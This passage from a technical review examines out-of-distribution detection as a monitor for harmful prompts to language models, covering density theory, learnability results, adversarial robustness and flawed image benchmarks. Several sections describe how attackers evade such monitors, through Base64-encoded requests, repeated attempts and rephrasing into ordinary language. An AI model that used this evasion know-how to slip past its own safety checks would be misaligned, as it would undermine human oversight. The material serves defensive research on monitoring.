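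OOD detection has one advantage over a filter that judges content. Wei and colleagues warn that a filter unable to decode Base64 cannot recognise a threat written in it, and they conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. An OOD detector can flag the string as unusual without decoding it, but it would also flag a birthday poem in Base64 for the same reason.

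### An example with four kinds of prompt

Suppose a monitor can tell only which of four kinds a prompt belongs to. The shares below are invented:

| Kind of prompt | Share of safe traffic | Share of harmful traffic | Harmful share ÷ safe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Role-play | 7% | 20% | 2.9 |
| Encoded text | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| Rare language | 1% | 0% | 0 |

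A detector fitted only to safe traffic would flag the rarest kind first. Someone who knew both columns would start with the highest ratio of harmful to safe. As the threshold loosens, the two approaches flag these kinds in turn:

| Rarest first | False alarms | Caught | Highest ratio first | False alarms | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare language | 1% | 0% | Encoded text | 2% | 30% |
| + encoded text | 3% | 30% | + role-play | 9% | 50% |
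| + role-play | 10% | 50% | + ordinary questions | 99% | 100% |
| + ordinary questions | 100% | 100% | + rare language | 100% | 100% |

Ranking prompts by the ratio catches at least as many harmful prompts as any other ranking based on the same information, at the same rate of false alarms. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.

The AUROCs are almost the same, at 0.71 for rarity and 0.72 for the ratio, even though the rarity approach blocks every speaker of the rare language without catching a single harmful prompt. Half of the harmful prompts are ordinary questions, and either approach can catch them only by flagging another 90% of safe traffic.

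A detector that ranks by rarity behaves as if harmful prompts were spread evenly over the four kinds, with 25% in each. The ratios would then be 0.28 for ordinary questions, 3.6 for role-play, 12.5 for encoded text and 25 for the rare language, so ranking by ratio would put the rarest kinds first. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, in general, flagging low-density inputs is equivalent to comparing the reference density with a uniform one.

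To match the better ranking, a detector trained only on safe prompts would need a built-in assumption that attackers almost never use the rare language, so that its share of harmful traffic is less than one ninetieth of the share made up of ordinary questions. This assumption may well be true, but safe traffic contains no evidence about it.

### Why density depends on representation

Rarity also depends on how finely the monitor divides up the traffic. Suppose it splits ordinary questions into 100 equally common topics, each with 0.9% of safe traffic and 0.5% of harmful traffic. Every topic is now rarer than the rare language, so the rarest-first detector would flag all the ordinary questions before anything else. It would flag 90% of safe prompts to catch 50% of harmful ones. The ratio of harmful share to safe share is still 0.56 for each topic, so the ranking by ratio does not change.

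Le Lan and Dinh prove a similar result for continuous inputs, such as the lists of numbers (embeddings) that language models use to represent text. If an invertible function $f$ converts an input $x$ into a new representation, its density becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|}$$

The denominator measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Stretching spreads the data out and so lowers the density.

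Suppose each prompt is a single number between 0 and 1, with 90% of safe prompts spread evenly over the lower half and 10% over the upper half. The densities are 1.8 and 0.2, so prompts in the upper half look more unusual. If we stretch the lower half to 18 times its length and keep the upper half's length the same, the densities become 0.1 and 0.2, and prompts in the lower half look more unusual. The prompts themselves haven't changed, and anyone could convert the numbers back.

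Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of representation can give each input almost any density. Requiring the data to follow a familiar distribution, such as a bell curve, does not solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions a suitable change can swap the densities of a typical input and an outlier without altering the overall distribution.

One of their examples involves no deliberate distortion. They generated an image of mostly near-black pixels with a few white ones. A person would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies, but they were all nearly the same shade, while the black pixels covered a range of colours a thousand times larger. The two groups therefore had the same density, and a perfect density model would have flagged a particular dark grey instead.

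They conclude that developers need to justify their choice of representation, because it carries hidden assumptions about which inputs are anomalous. A good embedding may place harmful prompts far from safe ones, but developers need harmful examples to confirm this. The ratio of two densities does not depend on the representation, because changing the representation multiplies both densities by the same factor. However, using the ratio requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed, which detectors trained only on safe prompts are meant to avoid.

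The theorem does not apply directly to the probabilities that language models assign to text, because text is discrete. Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of language and the way a model divides text into tokens cause similar problems, much as splitting ordinary questions into topics does. Embeddings are continuous, so the theorem applies to monitors that fit a density to them.

### Generative models and the typicality reply

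These problems with density also appeared in experiments. For example, Glow, when trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that two other types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 did the same. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

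In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that detectors should test for typical inputs instead of likely ones. The most likely outcome can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly all real sequences contain some tails, because there are so many more possible sequences with tails than without.

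Their test therefore flags inputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. For a batch of $M$ inputs, it computes

$$\left| -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(x_m) - H \right|$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the reference data. The detector flags the whole batch if the result exceeds a threshold.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images and only about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. When the batches held two images, it flagged only 42% of the house-number batches. This weakness on small batches matters for prompts because a monitor often has to judge a single message. The test did even worse on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs in 100 classes, where it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images.

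Nalisnick and colleagues note that if everything typical of the OOD distribution is also typical of the reference distribution, the test cannot reliably separate the two, however large the batch. They add that this is more likely when the reference data are more varied. General-purpose assistants receive extremely varied prompts, so harmful ones could easily fall within the typical range.

Researchers disagree about why the generative models failed. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) start from the same distinction as Nalisnick and colleagues, between typical and high-density inputs. On this view, a model can give outliers a high density without being faulty. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) dispute this explanation and blame errors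 in the models' density estimates.

Le Lan and Dinh respond that the second explanation assumes no input could come from both distributions. Under that assumption, a perfect model would give OOD inputs a density of zero, so any high density must be an error. But adding even slight random noise to the images would make the distributions overlap. The disagreement matters in practice because better generative models should make better detectors if estimation errors cause the failures, but even a perfect model could fail if the cause is the choice of representation.

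### What a detector can learn from safe data

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. For instance, in the four-kind example, a detector that flags everything except ordinary questions has a false alarm rate of 10%, but it catches nothing if all harmful prompts are ordinary questions.

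Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, ask which assumptions would be enough. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm $A$, given a sample $S$ of $n$ reference examples, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0 \text{ as } n \to \infty$$

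Here $D$ is a mixture of reference and OOD data, $R_D$ is the average loss from errors on that mixture, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of detection rules the algorithm can choose from. For every mixture under consideration, the algorithm must approach the best available rule as it receives more reference data, without training on any OOD examples.

If every mixture is possible, no algorithm can do this, because the two distributions can overlap, and the best rule then depends on facts that cannot be learned from reference data. In the four-kind example, suppose 1% of prompts are harmful. Out of 1,000 prompts, flagging encoded text would cause about 20 false alarms and catch 3 harmful prompts, so a rule that minimises total errors should not flag it. If 10% are harmful, flagging it would cause 18 false alarms and catch 30 harmful prompts, so the rule should flag it. The safe training data would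 look the same in both cases.

Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, detection remains unlearnable for many common sets of rules, including those that neural networks usually produce. It becomes learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of rules is flexible enough. Prompts of limited length form a finite set, but this helps little in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> different prompts of 100 tokens.

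Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen the negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that non-overlapping distributions are not always learnable, even with no restriction on the rules and when the number of examples needed can vary from one distribution to another. Any finite set of safe examples leaves gaps, and OOD inputs might lie in them.

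They also prove that detection is learnable under stronger assumptions, such as when every OOD input is at least a fixed distance from every reference input. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a known safe example and flag the rest, and its false alarms become rarer with more safe examples. Detection is also learnable if the distributions don't overlap and either the reference density or the OOD density is sufficiently smooth.

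The assumption of a fixed distance is plausible for some images. Fang and colleagues consider detection learnable when OOD images clearly differ from the reference images in both subject and style. The assumption is much harder to defend for prompts. "How do I take my website offline?" and "How do I take my rival's website offline?" differ by one word, and an embedding could place them very close together. Questions that both innocent and malicious users ask in the same words violate even the weaker assumption of no overlap.

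These theorems concern what an algorithm can guarantee in the worst case, so they don't rule out a detector that works well on a particular service. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. The theorems also allow for an ideal choice of detector, whereas scores taken from a classifier face a further difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that classifiers aren't trained to learn the features that would separate OOD inputs.

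### When attackers choose the inputs

An AUROC measures performance on a fixed distribution of harmful prompts, but real attackers can change their prompts in response to the detector. If the attackers in the four-kind example switched entirely to ordinary questions, the rarest-first detector would still flag 10% of safe traffic, but its catch rate at that threshold would fall from 50% to zero. Its AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

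Attackers can also try repeatedly. Most of the individual attacks that Wei and colleagues tested worked on fewer than half of the prompts, but for each of the 32 prompts, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. If a detector had an independent 95% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker with 50 tries would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a service can ban an account after a few flags, but a high average catch rate still offers limited protection against a persistent attacker.

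In 2022 the computer scientist Florian Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial inputs is, in one sense, nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. His result concerns inputs that an attacker has altered by a limited amount, such as images with slightly changed pixels. Suppose a system accepts and correctly classifies an original image $x$. Suppose also that it either rejects or correctly classifies every version of $x$ within a distance $\varepsilon$. Tramèr showed how to turn this system into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$:

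1. Given a possibly altered image $z$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the system accepts.
2. Return the system's label for that image.

If the attacker moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $z$, the search can always find an accepted image, because $x$ itself is within range. Any image it finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The system accepts an image that close to $x$ only if it labels the image correctly, so its answer is correct.

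The search would take too long to be practical, but the proof shows that a robust detector would contain the information needed for a robust classifier. Researchers have found robust classifiers very difficult to build, so claims of a robust detector deserve similar scepticism. The result applies less neatly to prompts, because changing one word can make a safe request harmful, and there is no agreed distance within which the meaning stays the same. The result also counts false alarms on unaltered inputs as errors, so a detector that blocks a large share of harmless prompts could be robust without implying a good classifier.

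Image researchers have made detectors more robust to small changes. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) compared detectors on OOD images in which an attacker could change every pixel slightly. It concluded that a detector is highly unlikely to withstand this unless it was trained on such attacks. Five methods trained this way did better than the others.

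One of the five, GOOD, also provides a certificate, which is an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for all images within a set pixel change of a given OOD image. If the limit is low enough, no change within that range can cause the image to be classified as in-distribution. The certificate doesn't cover larger changes, and someone attacking a language model can rewrite the whole prompt.

Evading a detector may still make an attack less likely to succeed. If the detector reliably flags encoded text, attackers have to write in more ordinary language, where safety training is likely to work better. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to only 3% of the unaltered prompts. Attackers would therefore need a prompt that the detector does not flag and that still gets past the model's safety training. Attacks based on competing objectives might do both, since they can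 use fluent English and do not depend on a gap in the safety-training data.

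## How the scores fared on image benchmarks

The formulas alone do not show which score works best, so researchers compare scores on benchmarks. They train a classifier on one image dataset, the reference, and treat datasets with different classes as OOD. They then run the detector on new reference images and on the OOD images, and measure how well the scores separate the two groups. This design assumes that every image is in the correct group and that the groups differ mainly in subject, but neither assumption holds for several popular datasets.

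### From small images to OpenOOD

Early benchmarks used low-resolution images. When Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score in 2020, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and took their OOD images from six common test sets of textures, house numbers and scenes. Zhang and colleagues later left one of the six, LSUN-Resize, out of their benchmark because its obvious visual artefacts make detection trivial.

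By 2021, Huang and colleagues were testing GradNorm with ImageNet's thousand classes as the reference. Their four OOD sets were iNaturalist, SUN and Places (two collections of scenes), and Textures. Other researchers chose other combinations of datasets, which made results hard to compare.

The *OpenOOD* suite of 2022 offered a common set of tests. Its near group differs from the reference images only in subject, while its far group also has an obviously different style. Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, added larger tests and stricter rules. Some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors' settings on the test images, so this version supplies separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test sets. In the first version, the classes available for outlier exposure had also overlapped with the test classes, which turned OOD detection into ordinary classification.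 Version 1.5 removed this overlap.

The ImageNet test sets were grouped by difficulty, so detectors do worse on the near group partly by definition. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses these groups.

### The original results for energy and GradNorm

The papers that introduced energy and GradNorm both reported large reductions in FPR95. As usual in image papers, FPR95 here counts the OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts. The table gives averages over all the OOD sets in each test:

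| Reference data and network | MSP | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 51.0% | 33.0% | not tested |
| ImageNet, ResNetv2-101 | 77.0% | 71.0% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 64.5% | 51.3% | 41.0% |

The energy score lowered FPR95 by 18 points on CIFAR-10, but it raised average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919 and lowered it on two of the six OOD sets, Textures and house numbers. FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, so it can improve a lot while the score ranks images about as well as before.

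GradNorm beat energy with both networks, but the margin depended on the network and the metric. With ResNetv2-101, it lowered FPR95 by 16.33 points, its best-known result, and raised AUROC from 0.827 to 0.863. With DenseNet-121, it lowered FPR95 by 10.29 points and raised AUROC by less than 0.01.

### Later comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods under the same conditions. Their 2023 AUROCs for the four simplest scores are now historical, but newer papers still use them as baselines. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

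| Reference data | OOD group | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.549 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.576 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.825 | 0.728 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.843 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.760 | 0.765 | 0.759 | 0.730 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.903 |

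Energy and the maximum logit perform almost identically, never differing by more than 0.006. Both beat MSP on every far group, most clearly on ImageNet, but neither is meaningfully better on the near groups. GradNorm is the best of the four only on ImageNet's far group, which resembles the test in GradNorm's original paper. On CIFAR-10 it is only slightly better than guessing. These mixed results fit Igoe and colleagues' finding that GradNorm's feature norm helps with some classifiers and hurts with others.

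No method was best on every benchmark. ASH, which removes most of the network's internal activations and rescales the rest before calculating the energy, did best on ImageNet, with 0.782 on the near group and 0.957 on the far group. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than MSP on both groups.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) ranks detection methods on the four OpenOOD benchmarks. Energy ranked between sixth and eighth, MSP between eighth and seventeenth, and GradNorm between thirteenth and twenty-first. However, the paper's AUROCs for these three are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so the ranking adds no new evidence about how these scores perform.

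Evaluations from 2026 mainly add evidence about how much the network matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors, including all four scores in the table, on 56 ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet in different ways. It used eight OOD sets, and no detector was best for every network.

Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better at OOD detection only up to about 76% accuracy, the level of the standard ResNet-50, although many researchers had assumed that greater accuracy meant better detection. Above that level, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose, but the correlation was very weak (−0.08), so the safer conclusion is that extra accuracy stopped helping. Some modern training techniques, such as blending pairs of training images, narrow the range of the maximum logit and make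 its values for familiar and OOD images overlap more.

Changing the architecture can have a much larger effect. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for Swin-T, an image classifier built on the transformer architecture that language models also use. ASH, the best method with ResNet-50, averaged an AUROC of 0.454 on Swin-T, which is worse than guessing, while MSP averaged 0.825. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar drop and suspected that most detectors are tailored to convolutional networks such as ResNet. If so, a high position on an image leaderboard is weak evidence of how a score will perform on a guard model, which is usually a transformer.

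### OOD images that contain familiar objects

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked whether the OOD sets used with ImageNet were really OOD. They looked through 400 random images from each set for objects belonging to ImageNet's thousand classes:

| OOD set | Images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
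| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap, as with hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. In other cases the object is incidental, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky".

Some images labelled out-of-distribution contain objects from ImageNet classes, so a benchmark can penalise a detector for correctly accepting them. One picture shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the pole with enough confidence to accept the picture. The benchmark counted this as an error, but it counted a success when a weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and rejected the picture.

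Even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places, because at the FPR95 threshold it would accept about 95% of the pictures with ImageNet objects, as it would other familiar pictures. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GradNorm's FPR95 on Places was 61% with one network and 54% with the other. Figures this close to 57% cannot be used to tell which detector is better, because a detector can lower its FPR95 by rejecting pictures of familiar objects.

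AUROC has the same problem. On SSB-hard, a perfect detector would correctly rank the 58.4% of images that are really OOD and do no better than chance on the rest, giving an AUROC of about 0.79. SSB-hard is one of the two datasets in OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet, so the near AUROCs of around 0.76 understate the detectors' performance.

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images and tested MSP and the Mahalanobis distance again with a vision transformer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the average for each class, scaled by how much the features normally vary. On Species, a collection of wildlife photographs with 57% contamination, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance, so cleaning also widened the gap between the two methods.

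They then built a new test set, NINCO, from 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by hand. With one vision transformer, energy and the maximum logit had a clearly lower average FPR95 than MSP. For the maximum logit, this advantage came mostly from the easier classes. Across all the networks they tried, energy did not consistently beat MSP. The methods that beat MSP fairly consistently used the network's features, with either a modified Mahalanobis distance or the angle between an image's features and the average features for each class.

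The feature-based methods also had weaknesses. With a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white or grey image as in-distribution, while MSP rejected them all. Even the best combination on NINCO accepted 84% of doughnut images, which it misclassified as bagels, and 98% of Galápagos fur seal images, which it misclassified as sea lions.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for OOD images inside ImageNet itself. They started with 2,597 validation images that earlier annotators had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Of these, 655 showed something outside the ImageNet classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 contained an ImageNet object, and the annotators could not settle on a label for the remaining 980.

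No combination of model and detector had an FPR95 below 51% on the 655 images, and the best classifier trained on ImageNet scored 64.4%. These images are hard cases, since they had already misled the people who checked ImageNet's original labels. The results show how badly detectors can do when OOD inputs closely resemble familiar ones, but not how often such inputs occur.

### New subjects mixed with new styles

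Even an OOD set with no familiar objects can mislead if its pictures come from a different source, because a detector may respond to their style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove this difference. They took 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the thousand ImageNet classes come, whose makers had collected all the images in the same way. They excluded classes that overlapped in meaning with the reference classes or that people could not reliably tell apart from them, as with violas and violins.

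They averaged AUROCs over 13 networks:

| Familiar images | OOD images | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | OpenImage-O | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.876 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet-OOD | 0.480 | 0.404 | 0.389 |

On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source than ImageNet, the maximum logit and energy beat MSP by about 0.03. On ImageNet-OOD, which comes from the same source as ImageNet, the advantage shrank to 0.007 for the maximum logit and 0.001 for energy.

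The last row compares new subjects in ordinary photographs with familiar subjects in unusual styles, taken from the ImageNet-R dataset. All three scores had an AUROC below 0.5, which means that the familiar subjects usually scored as more unusual than the new ones. Energy had the lowest AUROC.

For example, one photograph of an ostrich ranked as more familiar than over 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images on both MSP and energy. After the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. The photograph still ranked above 95.3% of the OOD images on MSP, but above only 83.7% on energy.

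Yang and colleagues also tested the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network gives a detector no basis for scoring one image as more familiar than another, so every AUROC should be about 0.5. The AUROCs were about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored blurred images as unusual and noisy ones as familiar, so some of their response to image quality has nothing to do with the training data.

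The maximum logit kept a small advantage over MSP because it scored ImageNet pictures that the classifier had mislabelled as more familiar, not because it scored new subjects as more unusual. When the goal was to catch every wrong answer, whether the subject was new or familiar, MSP did better, with an AUROC of 0.869 against 0.841. A monitor meant to catch a guard model's mistakes has the same goal.

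Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of familiar subjects to the in-distribution side. MSP's AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.760 to 0.608 for the near group and from 0.852 to 0.723 for the far group. GradNorm's fell less, from 0.730 to 0.627 for the near group and from 0.903 to 0.835 for the far group, and its final scores were higher than MSP's in both groups. Yang and colleagues did not test GradNorm, so their conclusion that newer scores are more sensitive to style than MSP may not apply to it.

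ImageNet-OOD may not fully remove the difference in style. Rozumnyi and colleagues argue that both ImageNet-OOD and NINCO take images from outside the original thousand-class dataset, which may leave differences that a detector can exploit.

### Rankings that change with the datasets

Detector rankings can change even with cleaner images. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared three popular detectors, MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, on 16 pairs of reference and OOD datasets. ODIN is a version of MSP that changes the temperature and slightly alters the image first. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but with a tenth of the training data it beat ODIN on only 3.

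The title slightly overstates the disorder, since with the full training data MSP did worse than each of the other two methods on 14 of the 16 pairs. But with less training data, MSP did better than the Mahalanobis distance on 9 pairs. A team with few reference examples could therefore choose the wrong method by relying on results from a large dataset.

Two artificial examples show why no method can be best every time. Each has two classes of points on a plane, with a straight boundary between them. In the first, the OOD points lie far from the boundary and from all the training points. The classifier assigns them very high confidence, so MSP has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and to a few stray training points. MSP has an AUROC of 1 and the distance method has 0.325.

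A score based on distance could therefore catch a strangely formatted jailbreak that MSP misses because the guard model confidently calls it safe.

The performance of outlier exposure also depends on the choice of datasets. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues with CIFAR-100 as the reference, it reached an AUROC of 0.883 on the near group, compared with 0.803 for MSP, but the training outliers resembled one of the two near test sets. On the far group, which did not resemble the training outliers, it reached 0.814, lower than some methods that used no outliers.

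*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found the same instability in models that match images to written class names without any training on the reference classes. The best detector for these models changed with the reference dataset. The paper also found a photograph that appears in both Places and ImageNet, so one benchmark had labelled it as both familiar and OOD.

### What the clean benchmarks still support

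Some of these faults made detectors look worse, and Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that many detectors work better than researchers had thought. The two least contaminated sets in their survey, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, are both in OpenOOD's far group. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that plain MSP on Swin-T had an AUROC of 0.899 on iNaturalist and 0.858 on OpenImage-O. Even on ImageNet-OOD, which removes most differences in style, MSP reached 0.798.

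Simple scores also remain competitive on far-OOD images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) reports that the energy score slightly outperformed the paper's own method on Places365, a far-OOD dataset for classifiers of small images.

This is a reasonable defence of OOD detection as an additional check, but a much weaker defence of relying on it alone. In the original GradNorm paper, the best result on iNaturalist was an FPR95 of 24%, so the detector accepted about a quarter of the OOD images while rejecting 5% of familiar ones. Part of the separation on far-OOD sets may also come from style. That would not matter for a monitor meant to detect Base64 or strings of special characters, but a harmful request in ordinary English can resemble a harmless one as closely as a doughnut resembles a bagel.

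### What a prompt benchmark would need

A prompt benchmark can have all the same faults. Reading the prompts is the first step towards avoiding them. A set of supposedly harmful prompts may contain innocent questions, and a set of ordinary conversations may contain attacks. Either error would penalise a detector for classifying a prompt correctly, just as the pole beside the desert road penalised a correct detection.

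The designers also need to check the reference data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes tests on documents and text in which researchers label one of the classes a model was trained on as "OOD" because it resembles the others. The detector correctly treats the class as familiar, but this is counted as a failure. In one case the detector scored 0.326, which is worse than guessing, but it scored 0.911 after the researchers removed that class from the training and reference data. A benchmark for a new category of harm should likewise exclude that category from both the guard model's training data and the detector's reference set.

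*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, warns that large pretrained models may already have seen pictures like those used to test them, which would inflate the results. Language models may similarly have seen published jailbreaks during pretraining.

Harmful and harmless prompts should match in length, language, format and source, or a detector can succeed by recognising how each collection was written. ImageNet-OOD suggests a test for this, which is to compare plain harmful requests with harmless prompts in unusual forms, such as a birthday poem in Base64. If the detector rates the poem as more suspicious than the plain request, it is responding to form. Pairs that differ by a word or two, like the questions about taking down one's own website or a rival's, would serve as near-OOD tests.

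*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that a detector tuned on some images from an OOD dataset may learn to recognise that dataset, and that testing on other images from it will not reveal the problem. The remedy is to test on datasets that were not used for tuning, which for prompts would mean tuning on some collections of attacks and testing on others.

Results should cover several reference sets and guard models, with separate figures for each kind of harm, because a detector can have a good average score while missing one category almost entirely. Benchmark designers also have to decide what to do with prompts whose harmfulness is unclear. Rozumnyi and colleagues could leave out the 980 images their annotators were unable to settle, but a deployed monitor has to handle every prompt it receives. A benchmark that leaves out ambiguous prompts should at least report how many there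 were.

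## Experiments that explain why the scores miss cases

Benchmark averages don't show why a detector fails, so Li and colleagues designed experiments to separate the causes. They argue that neither logit scores nor feature scores measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Logit scores, such as MSP and energy, measure how unsure a classifier is about which label to choose. Feature scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data.

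The scores do fairly well on many benchmarks because unfamiliar inputs often produce low confidence or features far from those of the training data. But a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features it learned for trucks. Li and colleagues trace such errors to what classifiers learn in training, so they don't expect a better scoring formula to remove them.

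### Features the classifier never learned

The simplest experiment used a small network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). The network classified 95% of new images correctly, but using the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network only had to separate cats from vehicles, so training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats.

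Li and colleagues estimated how much this problem affects networks trained on all of ImageNet by building an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both ImageNet and OOD images. They tested it on further images from the same sets. A real detector has no OOD examples to train on, so the oracle's AUROC serves as an upper limit on what a feature score could achieve. They tried four networks, and on the harder OOD sets even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups.

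They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because the oracle can draw only a straight boundary and a curved one might separate more images. The oracle's performance is still a generous upper bound for a detector that has to work without OOD examples. The bound applies to logit scores too, because a classifier calculates its logits from the same features.

### Useful features that change with the OOD set

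Real detectors fell well short of the oracle, largely because the Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in the feature space, including many in which familiar and OOD images do not differ. To look for the useful directions, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to ImageNet and OOD images together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average and closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers.

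However, choosing the directions required the OOD images. With one of the vision transformers, using the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Two published variants, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only familiar data, but they brought little or no improvement with vision transformers.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a similar gap for documents and text. In 19 tests without contaminated classes, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels closed the gap. The gap was modest for scanned documents, where the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.86 to 0.94. It was much larger when a language model trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic was given posts on a new topic, Mac hardware. The classifier trained with OOD labels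 reached 0.88, but the detectors without labels reached only 0.51 to 0.60, probably because the posts were so similar to those on other computing topics.

### Doubtful labels and confident mistakes

Another problem with logit scores is that a classifier can be unsure about a familiar input. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that networks were less certain about these pictures than about other ImageNet pictures. Logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

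A classifier can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. Networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet pictures, so every logit score was about as good as guessing at telling the two apart. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so it accepted about two thirds of the OOD images. The maximum logit, energy and entropy all had averages above 60%.

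Li and colleagues repeated the test with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, the FPR95 was 95% to 96%, depending on the score, about the same as the 95% expected from random guessing. On QNLI, a set of questions and Wikipedia sentences, the FPR95 was 83% to 88% in the paper's detailed results, though the main text gives a higher figure.

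### Why the usual remedies fall short

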